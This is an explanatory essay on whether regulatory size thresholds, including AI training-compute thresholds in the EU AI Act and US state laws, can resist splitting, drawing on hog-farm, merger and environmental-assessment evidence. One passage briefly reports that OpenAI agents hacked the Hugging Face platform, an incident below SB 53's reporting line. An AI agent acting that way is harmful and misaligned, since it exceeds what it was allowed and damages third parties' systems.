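# Whether size thresholds in AI regulation can resist deliberate splitting and evasion

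## Size thresholds and why people split around them

A size threshold is a quantity above which a legal duty applies. Environmental law sets thresholds in hectares of land or tonnes of pollutant, and financial law sets them in dollars. Lawmakers have recently added training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included an early compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union and three American states now have compute thresholds in legislation.

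When a duty starts at a fixed size, people near the threshold have a reason to appear smaller on paper. The most common way is splitting, or dividing one undertaking into parts that each fall below the threshold. Environmental lawyers call this salami-slicing. In financial law, breaking up a transaction to avoid a report that the whole would trigger is called structuring. Regulators in both fields have dealt with the practice for decades, and their experience bears on whether an AI threshold measured in computing operations can resist splitting.

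Size thresholds are easy to apply. Anyone with a map can measure a site in hectares, and a company can work out its duties before it spends money. Lawmakers could instead tell officials to judge the danger of every project and regulate only the dangerous ones. Done well, that would be more accurate, but it is slow, and the person planning the project cannot know the answer until an official gives it.

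Thresholds also spare small actors. An audit or a safety plan costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so the same duty burdens the small firm more. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued in November 2026 that organisations with more resources could absorb the costs of a proposed federal AI threshold more easily than smaller rivals.

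However, the measured quantity is only a proxy for what the lawmaker cares about. A 50-hectare threshold would exempt 49 hectares of wetland and cover 51 hectares of old car park, even though the wetland may matter more. Such errors occur even when everyone behaves honestly, and splitting adds to them.

### When splitting pays

Suppose a law requires an environmental assessment for any housing project larger than 50 hectares, and a builder plans one of 60. The assessment and the delay would cost the builder $400,000, which is C, the cost of crossing the threshold. The builder could instead file two applications for 30 hectares each. That would require a second set of plans and fees and a second access road, for a total of $60,000, which is S, the cost of splitting. Splitting saves money when S is less than C. Here it would save the builder $340,000, and the same houses would still be built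 on the same land.

A builder owes nothing for 50 hectares but all of C, $400,000, for 51. The temptation is therefore greatest just above the threshold, where a small change to the plan avoids all of C. A 500-hectare project would need at least ten applications, and each additional part adds to S.

The sum changes if the authorities may catch and punish the split. Let p be the chance of detection and F the penalty. Splitting then pays only when

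S + p × F < C.

With a one-in-five chance of a $2 million fine, the expected cost of splitting rises from $60,000 to $460,000, and it becomes cheaper for the builder to pay for the assessment. A lawmaker can change any of these terms. An aggregation rule, which specifies in advance which parts the regulator adds together, raises S because two applications on paper no longer help, and the builder would have to actually separate the halves. Inspection raises p. Duties that grow gradually with size reduce the jump in C at the threshold. The comparison leaves out reputation and conscience, and many firms obey rules they could cheaply evade, so it predicts where firms will be tempted to split but gives little indication of how often they will do it.

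### Four things that people can alter

A size threshold compares a measure of some object, over some period, with a fixed number, and assigns the result to some person. Each of these elements gives people a way to evade the threshold.

The builder above altered the object by presenting one project as two. An AI developer might do the same by claiming that further training of an existing model created a new one, which is why the compute laws add later training to the original run. A factory with an annual emissions limit alters the period by building its second unit in January instead of December, so that the two fall in different years. An owner alters the person by putting each half of the business in a separate company. Many statutes address this by counting affiliates (companies that control one another or share a controller) as one.

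The measure is the subtlest of the four, because the number can fall without anyone splitting the activity. If a permit rule counts a plant's rated capacity, the owner may rate the plant below its real capacity. The AI counterpart is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The new model gains some of the other's abilities, but the operations used to train it understate the computation behind those abilities.

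Real schemes combine these methods. If a sister company applies for the second half of the housing estate two years after the first, the owners have split the project by object, person and period at once. A rule that deals only with simultaneous applications by the same applicant does not cover this.

### Avoidance, evasion and honest smallness

Three builders might each apply to clear 49 hectares. The first has a small project and needs only 49. The second plans to clear 98 and will apply for the other half next month. This is avoidance, which stays within the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. The third intends to clear 60 and has lied on the form. This is evasion, which breaks the law, usually by concealment.

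The three forms look alike when they arrive, but the regulator needs different tools for each. Evasion already breaks the rule, so the regulator needs inspectors and penalties to deal with it. More inspection achieves little against avoidance, because there is no lie to find. The lawmaker has to change the rule, either by counting the parts together or by adding an anti-avoidance rule, which disregards or penalises an arrangement because of its purpose or its lack of substance. Either change can also catch the first builder, whom the threshold was meant to spare, if a neighbour happens to have a similar plan.

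A builder who wanted 55 hectares may give up five of them purely to escape the assessment. This case, which matters a good deal for AI, is harder because the motive is the same as in avoidance, but the project really is smaller and the regulator has lost only the paperwork.

### Training compute and FLOP

To train an AI model, a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit its training data well. This takes many additions and multiplications on numbers that computers store in a format called floating point. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count gives the total number of operations, whereas the confusingly similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to a chip's speed in operations per second.

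For large language models, a common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That model would be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Running 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. Sacks put today's leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times the EU threshold.

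### The compute thresholds of December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of any law in this group. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute, the total across all the stages the law counts, exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers can contest this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

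Pressure to change the EU's compute threshold grew during 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The EU amended the Act in July, but the best-known changes concern other matters, such as the postponement of rules for high-risk systems (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). No new compute threshold had come to light by early December.

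The three American state laws share a template. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law in late 2025, and Illinois followed when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the Illinois thresholds closely match those of California's law and of New York's Act as later amended. All three laws apply to "frontier models" and set the threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

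Two federal proposals would displace these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Representative Lori Trahan among its sponsors, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department could raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. The other proposal is a discussion draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated to lawmakers and that *Politico* published in October after a leak. According to a post by Sacks, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), its threshold is 10²⁵. The draft may change, since Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company would rework it.

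| Law or proposal | Line | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Notify the Commission; evaluate and attack-test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Enacted; signed in late 2025 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report safety incidents |
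| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | Enacted; signed in late 2025 | Broadly as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Broadly as in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | 10²⁶ operations | Bill; in House committee when last recorded, in September | Publish a safety framework; yearly audit; for the largest developers, assessment by licensed verifiers |
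| Anthropic's draft (federal) | 10²⁵ FLOP, as reported | Leaked discussion draft, under revision | Third-party assessment of catastrophic risk; a court could block a model |

The compliance cost, C in the builder's sum, differs a good deal from row to row. The EU duties require engineering work, including the model evaluations and adversarial testing listed in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The state laws rely more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks. In this account, companies design their own safety practices and publish the reasons for them, and public bodies check the claims. For a developer that already writes safety documents, such a law may add only a modest cost, so the gain from staying below the threshold may also be modest.

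Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets two levels of duties, according to the General Assembly's official text, which predates the governor's signature. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Only large developers, which the bill defines by revenue, must also maintain a public safety framework and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year. A developer just over the compute line with little revenue therefore faces a much smaller C than a large company does.

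The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three such levels, and the top one brings in government-licensed verifiers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The test, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), is an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

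The other side of the sum is p × F, and in the EU F is large. Since August the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. The weak term is p, because a high fine does little if nobody can check the number that triggers the duty. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

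### Why compute looked hard to dodge

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They compared training compute with other measures regulators might use to identify risky general-purpose models, and judged it the most suitable then available. They argued that compute correlates with a model's capabilities, and that developers can measure it, estimate it before training begins, and show the records to outsiders. They also argued that it is hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less compute usually ends up with a weaker model.

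By this last argument, AI differs from the housing estate. Two estates of 30 hectares hold as many houses as one of 60, so the builder gives up almost nothing by splitting, and S is only fees and a road. But two models trained separately with 10²⁶ operations each do not match the capability of one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. A developer who splits a training run into separate models therefore loses some of the capability the run was meant to produce, and at the frontier of a competitive industry that loss could far exceed the cost of an audit. S would then exceed C even without inspectors.

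If the argument holds, it also makes avoidance much less of a problem. A developer who trains a smaller model to stay under the threshold is like the builder who gave up five hectares. The developer wants to escape the rule, but the resulting model is weaker and presumably less dangerous, which is roughly what the lawmaker wanted.

The word "usually" matters because the claim is about models made by the same methods, and it depends on the reported figure including all the computing that gave the model its abilities. A better training technique breaks the first condition. Distillation can break the second, and so can further training by another company if the law does not count it. Heim and Koessler themselves called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use the threshold as a first filter to choose which models to look at, and then to use evaluations and risk assessments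 to decide what the developer must do.

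## How often people stay just below a threshold

Economists look for responses to a threshold by measuring bunching, an unusual number of firms, deals or projects just below it. Studies have found bunching among American hog farms and corporate mergers, and they give a rough idea of how many firms respond and how. Nobody can yet say whether AI models bunch, because there are few large models and developers rarely disclose their training compute.

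### How economists measure bunching

Small firms outnumber large ones in most industries, so a count of the firms just below a threshold doesn't show how many are there because of it. An economist first has to estimate how many firms there would be at each size without the threshold. Economists usually sort the firms into size bands, draw a smooth curve through the bands well away from the threshold, and use the curve to estimate how many firms to expect near it. The excess is the number of firms observed just below the threshold minus the number expected from the curve.

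Suppose that a planning authority counts the housing projects on either side of the 50-hectare threshold for an environmental assessment:

| Size of project | Expected from the curve | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 45 hectares | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 45 to 50 hectares | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| 50 to 55 hectares | 90 | 64 | −26 |
| 55 to 60 hectares | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| Over 60 hectares | 130 | 130 | 0 |

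The 30 extra projects just below 50 hectares match the 30 missing above it, as they would if builders had trimmed their plans. The authority could report these 30 projects as a 30% excess over the 100 that the curve predicted in the band below the threshold, or as a 10% avoidance rate among the 300 it predicted above the threshold, where projects need an assessment. Published studies use both kinds of figure, so an excess of 40% among mergers and an avoidance rate of 8% among farms do not mean that merging companies are five times as evasive as farmers.

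Sizes can cluster just below a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law, such as people's preference for round numbers or the standard sizes equipment comes in. Careful researchers therefore look for a pattern that only the law could explain. If the threshold causes the cluster, the cluster should appear when the rule takes effect, move when the threshold moves, and be absent among firms exempt from the rule.

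### Hog farms below 2,500 head

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its water-pollution rules for large livestock farms. The threshold for hogs weighing 55 pounds or more stayed at 2,500 animals, so any new cluster of farms just below it would suggest that they were responding to the stricter duties rather than to a change in the threshold.

*Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012), by two economists at the US Department of Agriculture, uses the national farm census to compare farms that raised hogs to market weight in 2002 and 2007. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly across the threshold of 2,500 head, but by 2007 it dropped sharply there. The paper estimates that 8% of the farms near the threshold that could have come under the rules had stayed just below it.

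Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012) gives more detail from Sneeringer and Key's 2011 journal article. Of the farms that would otherwise have had between 2,500 and 5,000 hogs, 7.7% had fewer than 2,500. Among new farms the rate was 10.5%, probably because a newcomer can choose a size before paying for any barns. State rates ranged from about 20% in Ohio and Missouri to less than 3% in Nebraska and Wisconsin. States interpret and enforce the federal rules differently, so the cost of crossing the threshold and the chance of detection vary, but Sneeringer and Key could not trace the differences in rates to any particular state rule.

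Part of the cluster also has an innocent explanation. A standard modern hog barn holds 1,200 animals, so a farm with two of them has 2,400 and falls just below the 2,500 threshold by coincidence. *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (Sneeringer and Key 2010), a preliminary conference draft of the work, measured the excess at 1,200 and 3,600 head, the sizes of one-barn and three-barn farms, and subtracted the average of the two from the excess at 2,400. The draft's estimates of avoidance ranged from 4.6% to 7.6%, and the lowest, about one farm in 22, includes this correction. The correction is itself uncertain, because it removes some real avoidance if builders settled on 1,200 partly so that two barns would fit under the threshold.

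The draft also explains why the number of farms missing above a threshold may not equal the number of extra farms below it. The owner of a farm slightly over 2,500 head can do better either by shrinking to the threshold or by growing well past it, until the extra sales cover the cost of regulation. Some of the missing farms may therefore have grown rather than shrunk.

An avoidance rate of 5% or 8% may matter more than it seems to, even if the farms really are smaller. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade, Crespi and colleagues, 2025) matched state records of hog farms in Iowa, which raises about a third of American hogs, to pollution monitors downstream. Ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of the large farms that the 2003 rules covered, but pollution rose downstream of the mid-sized farms that they exempted. The researchers estimated that the rules had little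 discernible effect on water quality overall, because mid-sized farms had multiplied relative to large ones.

The data run from 2000 to 2012, according to Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025). Chen told the university that the rules had encouraged many small and mid-sized farms to enter the industry below the cutoff. Some of those farms would presumably have been mid-sized anyway, so the result doesn't measure avoidance alone. It does show a limit to the reassuring example of the builder who gives up five hectares to escape an assessment. Each farm that stays small may pollute less than a large one would, but pollution in the river falls little if new farms raise the remaining hogs.

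### Mergers below the notification threshold

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies before a merger if the deal's value is above a threshold. The agencies can challenge smaller mergers too, but they may never hear of them. Since 2005 the threshold has risen with the size of the economy, and by 2022 it was $101 million.

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) reports about 40% more mergers than expected just below the notification thresholds. An earlier post of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) describes the researchers' checks, which used deals by American firms from 2001 to 2019. The cluster moved each year with the threshold. Deals did not bunch below the following year's threshold, or in the hotel and real estate industries, which are always exempt from notification. Standard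 deal sizes or a preference for round numbers would not produce this combination, so the case that the threshold causes the cluster is stronger here than for hog farms.

The contracts also suggest how companies keep deals below the threshold. Deals just below it more often include an earnout, which is part of the price that the buyer pays later if the acquired business meets agreed targets. An earnout gives the buyer's managers more discretion over how they value the deal. Buyers in these deals also paid smaller premiums over the target's value and offered other benefits in return, such as payment entirely in cash, longer insurance cover for the target's directors, or a job for its chief executive after the sale. The two companies still combine as they would have at a higher price, but the deal's recorded value is lower.

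The same researchers found that these mergers more often joined direct competitors, particularly in the same state and in concentrated industries. When such a deal became public, rival firms' share prices rose, as they would if investors expected weaker competition. In retail, product prices in the affected markets also rose. The agencies would therefore often have wanted to examine these deals.

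Bunching shows only the deals that were made smaller to fit under the threshold. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) examines what happened after Congress raised the merger-notification threshold from about $10 million to $50 million in 2001. Notifications fell by 70%. Wollmann compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required notice, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Mergers between companies in different industries did not rise in the same way, so a general boom in small deals is an unlikely explanation.

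These companies went ahead with deals they would not have attempted under scrutiny, and they did not have to shrink or split anything to do it. The change in the threshold alone concentrated more than $50 billion of American output over the following ten years, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). A bunching study would miss nearly all of this consolidation, because a $20 million deal is far below a $50 million threshold.

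*Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, a 2023 follow-up by Wollmann, examined more than 123,000 American mergers announced between 1994 and 2011 and found that about 60% had no public price. Earlier studies had left these deals out. The omission matters because some parties may have kept quiet to avoid antitrust scrutiny, not just because their deals were trivial. Lawyers warn clients that an announcement can alert the antitrust agencies to a merger they would otherwise miss, and after 2001 deals without a public price became much more common relative to the rest. Mergers between competitors also rose among these deals, as they had among the newly exempt ones.

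Wollmann then recovered some of the missing prices. American accounting rules require listed companies to report the total cash they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and announced a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the recovered prices fell between $10 million and $100 million, in the range that the higher thresholds exempt. Wollmann concluded that earlier estimates had missed more than half of the output affected by exempt mergers between competitors.

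### Shrinking, splitting and misreporting look alike

The cluster just below 50 hectares can include projects that builders trimmed to 49 hectares, larger projects they split into parts of 49, and projects they lied about on the form. The regulator therefore can't tell from the cluster's size whether to add an aggregation rule, send inspectors or do nothing.

A study of bunching near the threshold can also miss splitting altogether. This makes it a poor guide to how often people split, which is the behaviour most aggregation rules address. The builder in the earlier example divided 60 hectares into two projects of 30, neither of which is close to the threshold. If many builders did this, there would be too few projects between 50 and 60 hectares and slightly too many around 30, where the authority would have no reason to look.

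The hog studies provide only indirect evidence on this. Sneeringer and Key's figures come from a statistical census, not permit applications, so farmers had less reason to lie. In the conference draft, farms also grew more slowly in the states where avoidance rose after the 2003 rules, which suggests that some farmers did hold back. But an owner who stops expanding one farm at 2,400 hogs and opens another nearby under a relative's name would produce the same pattern in the data. The draft treats staying below the threshold as a form of compliance, which is accurate for a farmer with only one farm.

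The merger evidence is better on this point because researchers can read the contracts. Earnouts and low premiums suggest that companies lowered the measured size of their deals without changing the substance. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) studied unreported mergers with listed targets, where the parties are unlikely to have manipulated the size of the deal. Those mergers still reduced competition, and the firms involved spent less on research and produced fewer patents than firms in reported mergers. Small deals can therefore do harm even when nobody has manipulated their size, and an anti-avoidance rule aimed at manipulation would not cover them.

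A regulator that can demand records can find more than an outside researcher can. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust agency, ordered the five largest American technology companies to list every acquisition of the past decade. As Wollmann recounts, the resulting report revealed more than 1,000 mergers that the companies had not been required to notify regulators about. Many would have crossed the threshold if it had counted debt, deferred pay and later payments to the sellers. Public deal values left these amounts out, so a study based on them could not have found this.

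### Whether AI models bunch

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation goes into the company's Claude models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some considerably less. McCandlish wrote on X that these included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The original poster added that, according to a clarification by McCandlish, the figure covers post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text.

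These models are below 10²⁶, which is also the threshold in the three state laws, but that is not evidence of avoidance like the hog farms'. Bunching is a cluster just below a threshold, and these models need not form one, since some are far below it. A developer who wanted to escape the state laws while giving up as little capability as possible would train a model to just under the threshold.

Companies also have a financial reason to keep training runs small, whether or not a law sets a threshold at 10²⁶ operations, because getting the same model with less computation saves money. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the large AI companies invest heavily in efficiency, including experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to an expensive run.

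Anthropic has also recommended since June that lawmakers lower the compute threshold for large developers tenfold, to 10²⁵. A company trying to stay below the threshold would be unlikely to ask for this, though it may have commercial reasons to favour stricter rules. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company considers its training more efficient. He argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone would miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents had hacked the platform and that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53.

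Developers also probably gain little by keeping a model just below the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶. A model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ is still above the EU's threshold and subject to its heavier duties. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10²⁶. If so, the state laws' company-wide duties already apply to Anthropic, and keeping one more model below the threshold would avoid little beyond that model's own paperwork.

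None of this shows that no developer stays below a compute threshold on purpose. To test for that, an economist would need a count of models by size, and the numbers are small. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast how those counts would grow by the end of 2028:

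| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning projected that the world's total AI computation would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In their forecast, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date stayed roughly level, at a median of 14 to 16 a year, so a threshold that rose with the largest run would cover a much steadier number of models than a fixed one.

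A forecast of this kind is close to what a bunching study needs, which is an estimate of model sizes if developers did not respond to the law. Kumar and Manning noted that the rules could make developers less willing to release models above a threshold, so the actual count could be lower than their forecast. But their range for 10²⁶ runs from 45 to 148 models, too wide to detect a shortfall of a dozen. More efficient training would also reduce the count above 10²⁶, so even a large shortfall would have at least two possible explanations.

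The small numbers also weaken a direct test. Suppose the curve predicts five models in the band just below 10²⁶ and seven appear. That 40% excess is as large as the one Kepler and colleagues found for mergers, but with an average of five, chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in four. Chance would not plausibly explain 700 deals where 500 were expected.

People outside the companies also don't know the sizes well enough. Developers generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and release only scattered details. In March 2025, for example, Willison (2025) quoted a writer's note that Anthropic had said its Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published a curve of how well the company's models predict text and remarked that laboratories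 rarely share such data. Such a curve helps to track progress, but it does not show how many operations went into training each model.

Outside estimates can be wrong by more than the width of any useful band. Nesov had guessed that one generation of Claude Opus models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the state threshold. After McCandlish's statement, he considered what would follow if the figure were a quarter of that, which would put the same models below the threshold. Such estimates are difficult partly because outsiders start from the number of chips and the training time, but the number of operations a chip performs in that time depends on the number format the developer used, which outsiders also have to guess.

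The public lists also rely on rough estimates of computation. *Models over 1e25 flop*, a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts Aramco's Metabrain at 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and marks the estimate as low-precision. An error of 10% could put the model below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. For Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI inferred the computation from benchmark scores. If a developer found a way to get high scores with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, this method would place the model above the threshold, and a study looking for models bunched just below it would miss that model.

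Official records would be more accurate but would omit models just below the threshold, because providers only have to notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. To find out whether developers were bunching there, a regulator would have to collect compute figures from both sides of the threshold, much as the Federal Trade Commission collected information on the technology companies' unreported mergers. It would learn most when a threshold changed. If the Commission raised the EU threshold and a cluster of models moved up with it, as merger values have done each year, the threshold would be a much more likely cause of the cluster than improvements in training methods.

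## When several projects count as one in environmental assessment

If a builder splits a 60-hectare estate into two 30-hectare applications, the split barely shows up in a count of projects near 50 hectares. It comes to light when an opponent of the estate challenges both applications in court. Courts in Europe and the United States have heard many such disputes about environmental assessments, and their rulings give some idea of when separate applications count as one project and how much protection a rule against splitting provides.

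### Assessment and screening by size

An environmental impact assessment is a study of a project's likely effects on people, wildlife, land, water, air, climate and heritage. The developer supplies the information before an authority decides whether to permit the project, and the public can comment on it. The authority must consider the findings but may still approve a project that would do damage, so the duty is closer to the disclosure rules in California's AI law than to a limit on pollution.

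The EU's rules date from a 1985 directive that divides projects into two lists. According to the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), authorities must always assess the projects in Annex I, which include nuclear power stations, airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres and four-lane roads of at least 10 kilometres. Annex II covers projects that may or may not have significant effects, such as urban development. For these, each country decides whether an assessment is needed, either case by case or by setting thresholds. This decision, called screening, must take account of criteria such as the project's size, its pollution and its combined effects with other projects.

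For a developer, the cost of crossing the threshold (C) includes the study, the delay, and a public consultation that may rouse opponents.

### Four rulings of the Court of Justice

Ireland used to require an assessment for new forests larger than 70 hectares and for peat extraction on more than 50. The European Commission sued, and in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999) the Court of Justice of the European Union found both thresholds unlawful, because they were based only on size, when even a small plantation can destroy a bog, and because Ireland had done too little to stop developers from getting round them by splitting projects. The Court applied similar reasoning about size to urban development in the later WertInvest case, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess*.

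The forestry threshold already had an aggregation rule, which required applicants to add any adjacent land that they, or others on their behalf, had planted in the previous three years. This would have caught an owner who planted 40 hectares a year on one hillside. However, the Court pointed out that several developers could plant close together without any of them needing an assessment, as long as each kept within 70 hectares over three years.

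Something like this had happened in the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare. A survey had found 59 new sites where landowners had converted rough ground to pasture. The sites covered 256 hectares and averaged a little over four hectares each, while the assessment threshold for such work was 100 hectares. This could have happened without anyone splitting a project, but the Court still treated it as part of the same defect in Irish law, because projects with significant combined effects had escaped assessment.

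Ireland objected that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. The Court replied that the Commission did not need to, since the fault was in the wording of the law. Proving abuse would have been difficult, because authorities collect little information about projects too small to need an assessment. At Clonfinane bog in County Tipperary, for example, peat extraction began in 1994 on an area below 50 hectares. When the question of an assessment came up in 1996, the extraction had spread beyond 50 hectares.

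Madrid's rebuilding of the M-30 ring road was a plainer case of splitting. The city council divided the work into 15 projects. Only one involved work on more than five kilometres of existing road, the regional threshold for an assessment, although the whole scheme was far longer. The council denied any intention of avoiding the rules and argued that the directive did not mention urban roads. In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the Court rejected the argument about urban roads and held that splitting could not defeat the directive's purpose. It left the Spanish court to decide whether the parts belonged together, particularly in view of their proximity, similarities and interactions. These factors do not depend on the developer's motive, so a challenger does not have to prove that the council intended to avoid an assessment.

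A national border can also divide a project. The Italian company Alpe Adria Energia planned a power line of 48.4 kilometres to connect the Italian and Austrian grids. The directive requires an assessment for lines of its voltage longer than 15 kilometres, but only 7.4 kilometres were in Austria. The provincial government of Carinthia counted only those and decided that the line needed no assessment. In *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), the Court ruled that Austria had to apply the threshold to the whole line, and then assess the project in its own territory.

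Challengers had less success in *Regione Puglia* (2022). Italian law limits a permit for oil and gas exploration to 750 square kilometres. In 2013 the Australian company Global Petroleum applied for four adjoining permits off the coast of Puglia, each slightly smaller than the limit. The regional government argued that the company had split a single project of about 3,000 square kilometres. The Court held that EU law allows a country to grant one operator several adjoining permits if the combined area makes technical and economic sense and does not undermine competition. The environmental assessment must also cover the projects' cumulative effects. Splitting an exploration project to fit a national size limit therefore does not in itself breach the EU's Hydrocarbons Directive, as Stangl concluded in *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*.

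The ruling is consistent with the earlier ones because the limit of 750 square kilometres had a different purpose. It matched each permit to a workable exploration programme, within EU rules meant to stop one company from reserving more seabed than it could use efficiently. Staying below the limit did not let Global Petroleum avoid environmental review, since the Italian ministries reviewed all four projects. Italy also added together the permit areas held by companies in the same group, and accepted splitting up to a total of 10,000 square kilometres.

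### The English test for a single project

England took its assessment rules from the EU directive, and English judges have worked out in more detail when two applications count as one project. In the Swale case of 1991, the High Court held that an authority should not consider a proposal in isolation if it is "an integral part of an inevitably more substantial development". The judge observed that developers could otherwise defeat the rules with piecemeal applications.

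The current list of factors comes from a dispute near Canterbury. The council had permitted up to 370 homes next to a site where the housebuilder Redrow proposed another 250. The two applications had arrived within a month of each other, according to Landmark Chambers' *Dismissal of salami slicing style judicial review challenge to planning permission*. An objector argued that the council should have assessed them as one project. The High Court disagreed in *R(Wingfield) v Canterbury CC* (2019) and, as Lawrence, in *When two become one*, sets out, named four relevant factors:

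- **Common ownership.** The same person owns or promotes both sites.
- **Simultaneous decisions.** The same committee decides both applications on the same day, using reports that refer to each other.
- **Functional interdependence.** One part cannot work without the other, as with a wind turbine and its grid connection.
- **Standing alone.** A development that is justified on its own merits, and that its promoter pursues independently, is more likely to be a separate project.

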